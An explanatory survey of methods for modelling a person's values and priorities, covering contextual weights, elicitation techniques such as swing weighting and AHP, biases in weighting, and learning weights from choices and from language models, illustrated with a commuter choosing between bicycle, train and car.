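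They also make the weights for a context independent of the general ones, so a value can matter a great deal in general and very little in one setting, but updates are harder. If the commuter develops a heart condition and raises the general weight on health, the meeting-day weights stay as they were. The multiplier of four avoids this because it stores only the difference that the meeting makes. Two contexts can also hold at once, such as a meeting and a cold, and the definition has no rule for choosing between their weights. Tielman and colleagues' rule that the more specific entry takes precedence would help only when one context includes all the properties of the other.

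### Grouping situations by how they feel

All of this requires someone to list the conditions and their effects. Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2020), in *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values*, looked for a way to avoid asking about every new situation. They argue that a situation's physical facts often leave out what matters. For example, an evening out with friends usually promotes pleasure, but it may be miserable if people the user dislikes turn up, even though the place, time and activity are the same.

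In one study, 150 people each described two recent situations involving one other person. They rated each situation on eight psychological features, including duty, intellect, adversity, positivity and sociality. They also rated how far it promoted or demoted each of 21 values, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Automatic clustering worked poorly, producing at best two broad clusters with no clear boundaries. The researchers then sorted the situations into eight groups by hand, using the feature ratings but not the value ratings. Five groups strongly and significantly promoted or demoted at least one value. Situations high in positivity and low in duty and intellect averaged 6.82 for enjoyment of life, compared with 2.9 over all situations. Those high in adversity averaged −3.88 for safety, compared with 1.02 overall, but there were only ten.

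Roughly 50 of the 168 comparisons between groups and values were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about eight. The pattern is probably real, but it is of limited use for a personal value model. The researchers made the groups to fit these 300 situations and didn't test them on new ones. The averages also describe people in general. No group had a strong and significant effect on health or protecting the environment, two of the things the commuter cares about. For a situation that is new to the model, the groups could supply a first guess that the person could then correct.

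### Storing choices together with their triggers

A system could also store what the person would do in particular circumstances instead of storing weights. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, propose this for everyday moral preferences, such as whether a digital assistant should give up its user's place in a queue to someone in a wheelchair. They represent a preference as a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to a trigger, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped.

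A stored disposition links a setting and a set of available actions to the action the person would choose. The setting is a list of statements, each true or false. The designer scores each action from 1 to 5 on four possible reasons for it: its consequences for others, its consequences for the person, social norms and personal experience.

In one scenario, the user passes a private park with ripe fruit on the trees, an open gate and nobody around. The designer scores taking a fruit as (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it as (5, 2, 5, 4). Suppose the user would take one and rates their own reasons as (1, 5, 1, 5). The system checks whether the user's reasons resemble the designer's description by adding up the smaller number in each position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones:

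(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 0.75

This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the system stores the disposition. If it were below the threshold, the system would discard the answer. Discarding it seems a mistake for a personal model, because a user whose reasons differ from the designer's may still have a firm preference.

The model handles exceptions well. Someone who would otherwise leave a piece of fruit alone may take it if other fruit is rotting on the ground. The system can store both answers without identifying which weight changed. Adding a third option can also change the choice.

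New settings are harder to handle. Donati and colleagues don't commit to one method, but they suggest using the stored setting that differs in the fewest facts. Suppose the system has recorded that the commuter cycles on a clear day without a meeting and takes the train on a snowy day without one. A clear day with an important meeting differs from the first case in one fact and from the second in two, so the system would recommend the bicycle, while the weighted model ranks the car first. Counting facts treats trivial and decisive differences alike, and avoiding that requires some measure of importance. The proposal is also untested, since the researchers collected no answers from users.

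### Whether a list of conditions can be complete

Someone who keeps adding exceptions may wonder whether the list will ever end. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it (*Moral Particularism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, something looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue.

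A graph can record a reversal with one contextual factor, as when rain reverses the umbrella's effect on health. It is harder to know when the list of such factors is complete. A promise is a reason to do what you promised, unless the act is immoral, or someone forced you to promise, and so on. Dancy sees no obvious end to these exceptions. He adds that the absence of force isn't itself a reason to keep the promise, but only enables the promise to be a reason. Contextual factors preserve this distinction because they change an action's impact without becoming values themselves.

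Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that reasons can vary in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes how circumstances can remove or strengthen a reason. You may have a reason to make a remark because it is funny, but that reason can disappear if the remark is offensive and grow stronger if the mood is gloomy. Generalists argue that there may be a finite number of reasons and a finite number of circumstances that affect each one. Otherwise, they say, it would be hard to explain how wise people judge unfamiliar cases so reliably. Some particularists, who reject such principles, answer that even if the principles existed, they would be a cosmic accident. Richard Holton takes a middle position: every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them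 all.

The generalist reply shows that holism doesn't rule out a finite model, but the list could still be too long for anyone to dictate to a machine. A wise person may follow a regular pattern that would take more than a lifetime to write down.

Particularists usually deny that any finite rule leads from the separate reasons to the verdict, so they would also object to the weighted sum. Selim Berker argues that without such a rule it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means. If he is right, the commuter's impact weights mean little without some rule for combining them, though that rule need not be a simple sum.

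Holism has another awkward consequence, which particularists themselves have noticed. McKeever and Ridge explain in *Turning on Default Reasons* that if anything can be a reason in the right context, the colour of a shoelace risks having the same status as pain. One answer is that some considerations count as reasons by default. Pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, while the colour of a shoelace matters only if something makes it matter. This fits a graph with ordinary impact weights and a list of exceptions.

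Holton reads the moral principle "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. A personal value graph could be safer to use if the system attached a similar clause to its advice. If the commuter mentions something the graph doesn't cover, such as a broken wrist, the system should ask how it affects the choice before recommending the bicycle.

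### How far priorities move in practice

Researchers can measure how well people's general priorities predict their priorities in concrete situations. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected data from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Participants then picked questions they considered realistic and culturally important, such as whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. For each question, they chose the values that mattered to their judgement, ranked them and wrote an answer. The dataset contains 6,402 of these responses.

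A language model translated the chosen values into Schwartz's ten. The researchers then took pairs of values where a person had ranked one above the other in a situation, and checked whether the person's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's own questionnaire matched their rankings better than questionnaires from people with very different profiles, so it contained a little information about those rankings.

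Priorities also varied by topic. On law, rights and social justice, conformity had an average weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153. On personal life choices, the order reversed, with conformity at 0.115 and self-direction at 0.361.

The 53% probably understates what a good personal model could do. The language model's translation adds errors, and the questionnaire has only about two items per value. Participants also ranked only values they had already picked as relevant, fewer than three per question on average, so the test doesn't measure how well the questionnaire identifies values that don't matter to them at all. The questions were also culturally sensitive, and a choice such as how to get to work may be easier to predict.

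The reversal between topics is also an average over many people, and part of it may reflect relevance. Conformity comes up more often in questions about the law, even for someone whose priorities never change. But whatever the cause, a system that gives advice can't determine from general scores alone which value should come first in a particular case.

Yao and colleagues also found that the priorities people gave were most alike within the same culture and topic. This partly supports reusing weights across related situations, although they compared members of a culture and didn't follow individuals. For the commuter, the system could reasonably start with weights from earlier travel decisions and ask again before using them to compare job offers.

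## Setting weights by asking the person

The importance weights came from the commuter's answers to a few questions. Decision analysts have several standard ways of asking, and the choice of method affects both the weights and what they mean.

| Procedure | Question to the commuter | Answers for 4 values | Answers for 10 values | What a weight means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is health, from 0 to 100? | 4 | 10 | A general attitude |
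| Point allocation | How would you divide 100 points among your values? | 4 | 10 | A share of total concern |
| Swing weighting | If the most valuable improvement is worth 100, what is this one worth? | A ranking and 3 ratings | A ranking and 9 ratings | The worth of going from worst to best on one value, compared with the others |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) | Which of these two values matters more, and how many times more? | 6 | 45 | A ratio of importance |
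| Trade-off questions | How much punctuality would be worth as much to you as this exercise? | A ranking and 3 matches | A ranking and 9 matches | A rate of exchange between values |

### Rating and dividing points

In direct rating, the person rates the importance of each value, and the system divides each rating by the total to get a weight. Ratings of 90, 80, 60 and 70 for punctuality, health, money and emissions add up to 300, so the weights are 0.30, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.23. People can easily rate everything highly, which leaves the weights nearly equal. Point allocation prevents uniformly high ratings because the person divides a fixed number of points among the values, so giving more to health leaves fewer for the others. The system calculates the weights in the same way, but if a fifth value is added, the person has to divide the points again.

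The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns that people often give different ratings when asked again, while their rankings tend to stay the same. It therefore recommends asking for a ranking before any numbers. It also rejects weights based only on a criterion's name. For example, safety may get a huge weight because it sounds important, even if the options hardly differ in safety.

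### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids this problem by asking about a definite improvement. Suppose the commuter's impact scales run between these points:

| Value | Worst (impact 0) | Best (impact 1) | Raw swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 50% of trips arrive by nine | 100% arrive by nine | 100 | 0.40 |
| Health | No exercise | 40 minutes of exercise a day | 80 | 0.32 |
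| Money saved | Travel costs €8 a day | Travel is free | 40 | 0.16 |
| Low emissions | 2 kg of CO₂ a day | None | 30 | 0.12 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. The commuter imagines a journey that is at its worst on all four values.
2. They choose the one value they would most like to move from worst to best. This is punctuality, which gets 100.
3. They rate the other improvements against that one, giving 80 to health, 40 to money and 30 to emissions.
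4. The system divides each number by the total, 250.

The commuter can now check the weights by turning them into a trade-off between money and punctuality, which most people would find easier to judge than a weight of 0.16. If value rises evenly along each scale, €8 is worth 0.16, so €1 is worth 0.02. Fifty percentage points of punctuality are worth 0.40, so one point is worth 0.008. The commuter should therefore be willing to pay €4 a day to arrive on time for 10 more trips in every 100.

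Analysts still use the method. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used it in individual interviews with 11 stakeholders. The researchers also asked how value changes along the most important scales, since the first euro saved may matter more than the last.

### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose the commuter's employer starts paying half of all travel costs. The money scale now runs from €4 to €0, so if every euro matters equally, the raw swing for money should fall from 40 to 20. The new total is 230, and the weights become 0.435 for punctuality, 0.348 for health, 0.087 for money and 0.130 for emissions. The commuter's attitude to money hasn't changed, and €4 is still worth ten points of punctuality. If the system kept the old weights with the new scale, it would treat each euro as worth twice as much as before.

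In experiments, people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Researchers measure this with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if weights change as much as they should and 0 if they don't change at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index, found under-adjustment with both methods they tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) gives their average index as 0.34. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods, and Monat reports an index of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. One of Fischer's explanations is that people who rate importance use a range of their own, whatever range they are shown.

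Monat gives an example in which this leads to a bad choice. A buyer weights price at 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style at 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If each scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the cheapest car scores 7 and the most expensive scores 3. But the cheapest costs only $200 less than the most expensive, and it is worst or joint worst on everything except price. With fully corrected weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.21 to 1.79. With weights that match an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting, the cheapest still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

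Monat fixes the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes the person could reasonably imagine, instead of the best and worst options currently available. This suits a personal value model, because the available options keep changing. When the employer starts paying, the commuter's system could keep the scale from €8 to nothing and change the car's impact on money from 0 to 0.5. Monat would then use ordinary importance ratings, and argues that swing weights would correct for the range twice. This argument seems wrong, because the weight has to match whatever range the scale covers. It would be better to fix the range, ask the swing question about it, and store the range with the weight.

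### Trade-off questions

In a trade-off question, the person adjusts one of two imaginary options until both seem equally good. For example, one journey gives a commuter 40 minutes of exercise and gets them to work on time half the time. The other gives no exercise, and the commuter says how often it would have to get them there on time for them not to mind which journey they took.

An answer of 90% is 0.8 of the way up the punctuality scale, so health gets 0.8 times the weight of punctuality. Suppose the answers for money and emissions are 70% and 65%, which give multipliers of 0.4 and 0.3. The four weights must add up to 1, so punctuality gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.40, and the others come out the same as with swing weighting. If punctuality's value doesn't rise evenly along its scale, the system also has to ask how that value changes along the scale.

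The answers also depend on which value the person adjusts. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked people to weigh an apartment's rent, distance from work and distance from shops. When people adjusted their most important attribute, the average weights were 0.592 for that attribute, 0.272 for the middle one and 0.135 for the least important. When the questions were built around the least important attribute, the averages were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. One person's middle weight differed by 0.655 between the two versions. Sun and colleagues think people start at the worst level and don't move far enough from it.

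The researchers recommend asking in both directions and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. This gave intermediate weights for the top two attributes, which they interpret as less bias. But nobody knows the participants' true weights, and fitting both sets of answers will usually give intermediate weights anyway. The better reason to ask both ways is that a large disagreement shows the person is unsure. The questions are also hard. Of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, the researchers excluded 68 for answers that were out of range or suggested inattention or confusion.

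### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Thomas Saaty's AHP asks about two values at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the commuter says that punctuality is twice as important as health and four times as important as money, and that health is three times as important as money. The system enters each answer in a matrix, with its reciprocal in the opposite cell:

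| | Punctuality | Health | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punctuality** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Health** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Money** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The answers don't quite fit together, because the first two imply that health is twice as important as money, not three times. AHP finds a compromise by calculating the matrix's principal eigenvector. This is the set of weights w for which

A × w = λ × w

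where A is the matrix and λ is the largest number for which this is possible. With three values there is an exact shortcut: multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide by the total. The row products are 8, 1.5 and 1/12, with cube roots of 2, 1.145 and 0.437. The weights are therefore 0.558 for punctuality, 0.320 for health and 0.122 for money.

If the answers agreed perfectly, λ would equal 3, the number of values. Here it is 3.018, so the consistency index is (3.018 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.009. Dividing this by 0.58, the typical index for random answers about three values, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1. If the commuter had called health nine times as important as money, the ratio would be 0.22, so the system should ask again.

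A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. The commuter could compare "health" and "money" perfectly consistently without having any range in mind for either. Government Analysis Function notes that people can also compare swings in pairs, which would solve this problem. The scale is also coarse, since it uses only whole numbers from 1 to 9 and so can't record that punctuality was worth 1.25 times as much as health in the swing exercise.

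### Rank reversal

AHP can also score the options. Its original version makes their scores on each value add up to 1, so adding an option can reverse the order of the others.

Suppose a commuter cares equally about health and punctuality. The bicycle is nine times as healthy as the car, and the car is four times as punctual as the bicycle. If the scores for each criterion sum to 1, the bicycle scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 overall, and the car scores 0.45. Now the commuter gets a second, identical bicycle. The health scores become 9/19 for each bicycle and 1/19 for the car, and the punctuality scores become 1/6 for each bicycle and 4/6 for the car. Each bicycle now scores 0.320 overall and the car 0.360, so the car now ranks first.

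Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that AHP's rankings are arbitrary. He blamed the assumption that people can weight the values without reference to the options below them. In the example, the second bicycle nearly doubles the total health that the scores divide up, so a weight of 0.5 no longer means the same thing, which is the range problem again. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, show that linking the weights to how the scores are scaled prevents reversals. If the weights here change in proportion to the totals, health gets 0.613 and punctuality 0.387. Each bicycle then scores 0.355 and the car 0.290, the same ratio as before the second bicycle was added.

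Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) replied in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that rankings sometimes should reverse. They describe a woman who slightly prefers one hat to another. When the shop finds a second copy of her favourite, she buys the other hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. When uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend AHP's "ideal mode", which scores each option against a fixed best option and so preserves the ranking.

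The hat example shows that copies can matter, but only to someone who cares about uniqueness. A second bicycle in the garage gives the commuter no reason to drive. The ideal mode, which works by fixing the scale, is the right choice for most personal value models.

### Splitting a value into parts

A value tends to gain weight when a designer lists its parts separately. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described with three to six attributes. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight under several weighting methods.

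Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose the commuter moves only halfway from equal weights to the weights they really want. With four values, health ends up at 0.285 and punctuality at 0.325. If the list replaces health with exercise, air quality and accident risk, those three parts start with half the total weight and end up with 0.41, while punctuality gets 0.283, so the order reverses. But in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute sometimes lowered its weight. The paper suggests that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how strongly they feel about them.

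One precaution is to weight the parts of health against each other, then weight health as a whole against the other values, and multiply the two sets of weights. The Government Analysis Function recommends this, but suggests using the highest-rated part to explain the swing in the whole, which causes a new error if taken literally. Suppose health has two parts, and the commuter thinks each is worth as much as punctuality. All three should get a third of the weight, but judging health by one part gives health and punctuality 0.5 each, so each part of health gets only 0.25. The system should instead ask about all the parts improving together.

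### Whether equal weights are good enough

There are many ways to get weights wrong, and a system may not need them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that equal weights often predict as well as weights fitted to data. One example predicted how professors would rate 111 graduate students from their test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their college. The correlation with the ratings was 0.48 for equal weights and 0.38 for weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest. It was 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements, although that comparison included only 23 students. Equal weights were also slightly better at predicting first-year grades (0.60 against 0.57), but worse at predicting psychiatric diagnoses (0.34 against 0.46).

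Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and weights that a system estimates from a person's choices can do the same. Moderate errors in the weights make little difference to the result. Dawes notes that if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

On the commuter's ordinary day, equal weights produce the same ranking as before, with the bicycle at 0.85, the train at 0.60 and the car at 0.25. On the day of the important meeting, equal weights give the wrong result, because they still rank the bicycle first when the commuter's own weights put the car first.

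Dawes's result requires variables on comparable scales that all point in the right direction and aren't negatively related. The last condition often fails in personal decisions. People quickly discard options that are worse on everything, so the remaining options tend to be good at different things, as the car and the bicycle are. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the two sums above are uncorrelated. Equal weights also count a value three times if it is split into three entries. They are a sensible starting point for a system that hasn't asked the person anything yet, but they can't represent how one person's priorities differ from another's.

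### Letting a language model do the weighting

A language model can interview the person, draft weights for the person to correct, or answer the questions in the person's place. Recent evidence is discouraging about the last option. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and how much one offer's price would have to change to make it as good as another. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $220, it should also answer that the first is worth $80 more. The answers were inconsistent by large amounts, especially between the two kinds of question, and averaging repeated answers doesn't remove this kind of inconsistency. If the person's preferences fit a single scale of dollar values,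 at least one kind of answer must therefore be wrong about the person.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models play patients, doctors and managers. When the models rated criteria from 1 to 9, their ratings differed by role, but discussion between them could erase the differences. When they chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Information about the plans' outcomes improved predictions of new choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role. The researchers ran Qwen3.5 models on their own machines, so stronger models may do better. They didn't compare the answers with those of real patients or doctors.

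Interviewing the real person doesn't guarantee good weights either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for an hour and then predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. No part of the interview made the predictions reliably better than those of a model that knew nothing about the person, or than guessing the majority's answer. Questions adapted to the person's replies worked no better than fixed ones. A study of 46 people could miss a small benefit. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that the interviews brought out people's traits and not how they decide. For example, knowing that the commuter is careful with money doesn't show how much punctuality they would give up to save €4.

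Ordinary conversation gives a model some information about a person's broad values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), the scores a model inferred from people's chats correlated at about 0.58 with their own survey scores. When participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey chart represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in conversation.

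In *CritLens* (2026), the user describes a decision, such as choosing printers for a remote team, and a model drafts the criteria and pairwise comparisons on Saaty's scale. The software checks the consistency ratio, and the user reviews the result. This saves effort, but the model's numbers could easily become another anchor. It would be safer for the model to look up the commuter's fares and travel times, state the best and worst outcomes, and let the commuter give the first number.

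## Estimating weights from choices

A system can also infer the commuter's weights from choices, without asking how important each value is. The choices can be real ones, such as a month of journeys, or answers to questions like "would you rather take this train or that one?" Most people find it easier to choose between two options than to say how much of one value they would give up for another, and a system can record real choices without interrupting anyone. The method assumes that choices reflect values, but sometimes they don't, as when the commuter drives because the bicycle has a flat tyre.

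### The logistic choice model

A commuter who prefers the bicycle will still take the train now and then. The logistic choice model allows for this by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × [score(A) − score(B)]))

The consistency parameter k controls how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. On an ordinary day the bicycle scores 0.184 higher than the train, so with k = 10 the commuter chooses the bicycle about 86% of the time. With k = 0 they choose at random, and with k = 50 they almost never take the train.

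To fit the model, the software looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the commuter takes the bicycle on eight days out of ten and the train on the other two. With k = 10, the daily probability of the bicycle is 0.86 under the usual weights and 0.33 under the weights for the job where lateness gets people fired. Multiplying the probabilities for all ten days shows that the usual weights make this record about 97 times as probable as the other weights do.

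The probabilities depend only on k multiplied by the weights. Doubling every weight and halving k leaves them unchanged, so the software has to fix the total of the weights, usually at 1, before it can estimate k. Some researchers leave k out and let the overall size of the scores vary instead, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. In either version, the estimate of k or the size of the scores also reflects factors missing from the model. For example, a commuter whose choices look inconsistent may be following a steady rule about rain that the model doesn't include.

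### What choices cannot identify

If a commuter cycles every day for a month, the record reveals very little about their weights. Any weights that put the bicycle first will fit it perfectly if k is large enough. Occasional train and car journeys help, but three vehicles provide only two independent differences in score, because the gap between bicycle and car is the sum of the other two gaps. The model has four unknowns, k and three of the weights, since the total fixes the fourth weight, so even years of commuting with the same three vehicles would not determine them all.

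The problem is worse when two values always go together. Suppose every option has the same score on health as on low emissions. Weights of 0.32 for health and 0.12 for emissions then predict the same choices as 0.12 and 0.32, or 0.44 and 0. The choices can show the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. In the commuter's table, each vehicle has the same score on health as on money saved, so no number of journeys could show which the commuter cares about more.

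This does no harm until a new option satisfies one value without the other. An electric scooter produces almost no emissions but offers no exercise. Its score includes the weight on emissions, which could be 0.12 or 0.32, and that difference of 0.20 is larger than the bicycle's lead over the train. Two models that agree about every past journey can therefore give opposite advice about the scooter. A careful system would store the sum of the two weights as known and its division between them as unknown, and would ask the commuter before relying on a particular division.

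### Choosing the next question

Active learning chooses questions whose answers should tell the system most about the weights. The system keeps several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and looks for a question on which their predictions differ. Suppose it can't decide whether the commuter's weights for health and emissions are 0.32 and 0.12 or the other way round, and considers both equally likely. With k = 10, it could ask about these pairs:

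| Question | Chance of the first option if health matters more | Chance of the first option if emissions matter more | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle or car | 97% | 97% | 0 bits |
| Bicycle or train | 86% | 78% | 0.01 bits |
| Driving part of the way and walking for 40 minutes, or an electric scooter | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

In the last pair, both journeys are assumed to cost the same and be equally punctual. One gives the most exercise and the worst emissions, and the other gives the reverse. The expected information is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. If health does matter more, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take an average of about two answers to questions like the last one, compared with about 120 choices between the bicycle and the train.

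A simpler rule is to ask about the pair where the predicted chance of choosing either option is closest to 50%, but this can waste questions. The prediction may be near 50% because the weights are still uncertain, or because the person barely cares which option they get. In the second case, every candidate set of weights gives each option about a 50% chance, so the answer doesn't help narrow down the weights.

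Active learning can also make a system confident too quickly. If k is set to 50 when the commuter's real k is 10, a single answer to the last question, even a careless one, moves the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1.

A missing value causes a subtler error. If the commuter rejects the scooter for fear of falling off, a model without a value for safety will attribute the choice to health. Everyday choices might expose the mistake, but a system that asks only its most informative questions may never include them, so it is worth adding some at random and checking the model's predictions against them.

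### Learning the grounding and then the weights

So far we have treated the impact weights as known. Research on value system learning tries to estimate them too. First, people compare options on one value at a time, and the software learns a function, called the grounding, that scores any option on that value. Then it looks for the weighted sum of those scores that best explains a person's overall choices.

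Rankings on each value leave the sizes of the impacts open, so the software can settle on impacts that no weights can reconcile with a person's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example, adapted here to journeys. Suppose one journey is the fastest, another is the cheapest, and a third is in between on both. A traveller likes the fast one best and the in-between one least. The fast journey has impacts of 1 on speed and 0 on cheapness, and the cheap one has the reverse. The in-between journey's impacts could be 0.3 on both values, or 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on cheapness, since both versions fit the traveller's ranking of the journeys on each value. In the first version, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness give the fast, cheap and in-between journeys scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which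 match the traveller's order. In the second, no weights can match that order, because the in-between journey's score always lies between the other two.

The researchers therefore learn the grounding and the weights together, giving priority to the grounding. They tested this on 388 people in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two train journeys nine times. The model used three values, which were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The travellers hadn't compared the journeys on these values, so the researchers derived the comparisons from the timetable and the fare. They counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. If a journey was better on only one of these measures, which happened in 28% of cases, they left the comfort comparison to the software.

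One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of the choices, compared with 75% when the researchers fixed the grounding first, but it put practically all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that, in the undecided cases, the software fitted "comfort" to whatever predicted the choices. If so, we can learn little from the weight about comfort as travellers would understand it.

With three groups of travellers, the match rose to 84.5%. About 262 people fell into the group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 into the time group, and 38 into the cost group. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as overall. The software had no data on why people were travelling, so this pattern is some evidence that the weights reflect real priorities.

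These are still group weights. Nine choices are too few to estimate one person's weights with much confidence, so a personal system could start with the closest group's weights and adjust them as it learns more.

A neural network that didn't use the three values matched 96.4% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain what the travellers wanted. That may be right, but the percentages seem to come from the same choices the software learned from. The network had roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices, so it may have memorised some of the choices.

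### From single choices to sequences of actions

A drive to work is also a series of smaller decisions, one at each junction. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what someone is trying to achieve from sequences like this. In their 2026 work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat a journey's impact on a value as the sum of the impacts of its steps. With the grounding in place, the software finds the weights by repeating a loop:

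1. It guesses a set of weights.
2. It works out how an agent with those weights would travel.
3. It compares how often that agent and the real one use each stretch of road.
4. It raises the weight of any value that the real agent's journeys serve better than the simulated ones, and lowers the weight of any value they serve worse.

The method learns the grounding from comparisons of how much better one sequence is than another, which avoids the problem with bare rankings. If a value depends linearly on three measured features, comparisons among four well-chosen routes could in theory be enough. In practice, the researchers used 7,000 comparisons for the road network and 10,000 for a second test, in which firefighters balance professional caution against saving lives whatever the consequences.

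Both tests used simulated agents. In the firefighter test, the software recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose real weights were 0.2 and 0.8. It also predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs of sequences.

The road test produced the identification problem described above. One agent gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The software estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights led to the same routes as the real ones, apart from ties, because roads that save fuel also tend to save time. More observation would not have helped, since the software already had each agent's choice at every point on the map. Across all the road agents, the estimates predicted at least 95% of preferences between random pairs of routes.

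The simulated agents followed the kind of weighted sum that the software assumes. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but real commuters may not meet them.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a further extension, shows why it matters which sequences people compare. It again places simulated agents in groups with shared weights. In a firefighter test, software that learned from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5% of new preferences correctly. But an agent trained to act on the software's estimates behaved incompetently, because the fixed comparisons did not cover the situations that the agent's own actions led to.

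The improved version keeps asking about behaviour that the agent has recently produced in training. This raised accuracy to 96.8%, and the agent came close to one trained on the true values. In a driving test with achievement, safety and comfort as the values, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 90.8%. Some of the gain may come from having more answers. Still, a system that plans journeys should ask about the journeys it is about to recommend, even if its predictions about other journeys are good.

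### Learning the weights of reasons

A person's judgement about a case can also serve as data for estimating weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit) represents each case as a weighted argument graph. Its nodes are reasons for or against an option, and facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel those reasons. The option with the highest total is permissible.

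In the paper's example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece, and each reason has a weight, shown in parentheses. You promised your mother that you would eat the cake (2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy today, which counts against rewarding her (3). Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and your niece turns out to be sorry, which lowers the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

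The weights in this example are made up. The researchers use a genetic algorithm to learn weights from cases with known verdicts. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each list by the number of cases it gets right. It then combines parts of the better lists, changes some weights at random, and repeats the process 100 times.

The algorithm was trained on 200 cases and tested on 300 others, using randomly generated graphs with five options per case. With 50 reasons and other considerations in the graph, it got about 90% of the test cases right under the simplest rule for combining weights, and 92–95% under three other rules. Giving every consideration the same weight got 62–73% right. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing which facts support, oppose or modify which others, before any learning.

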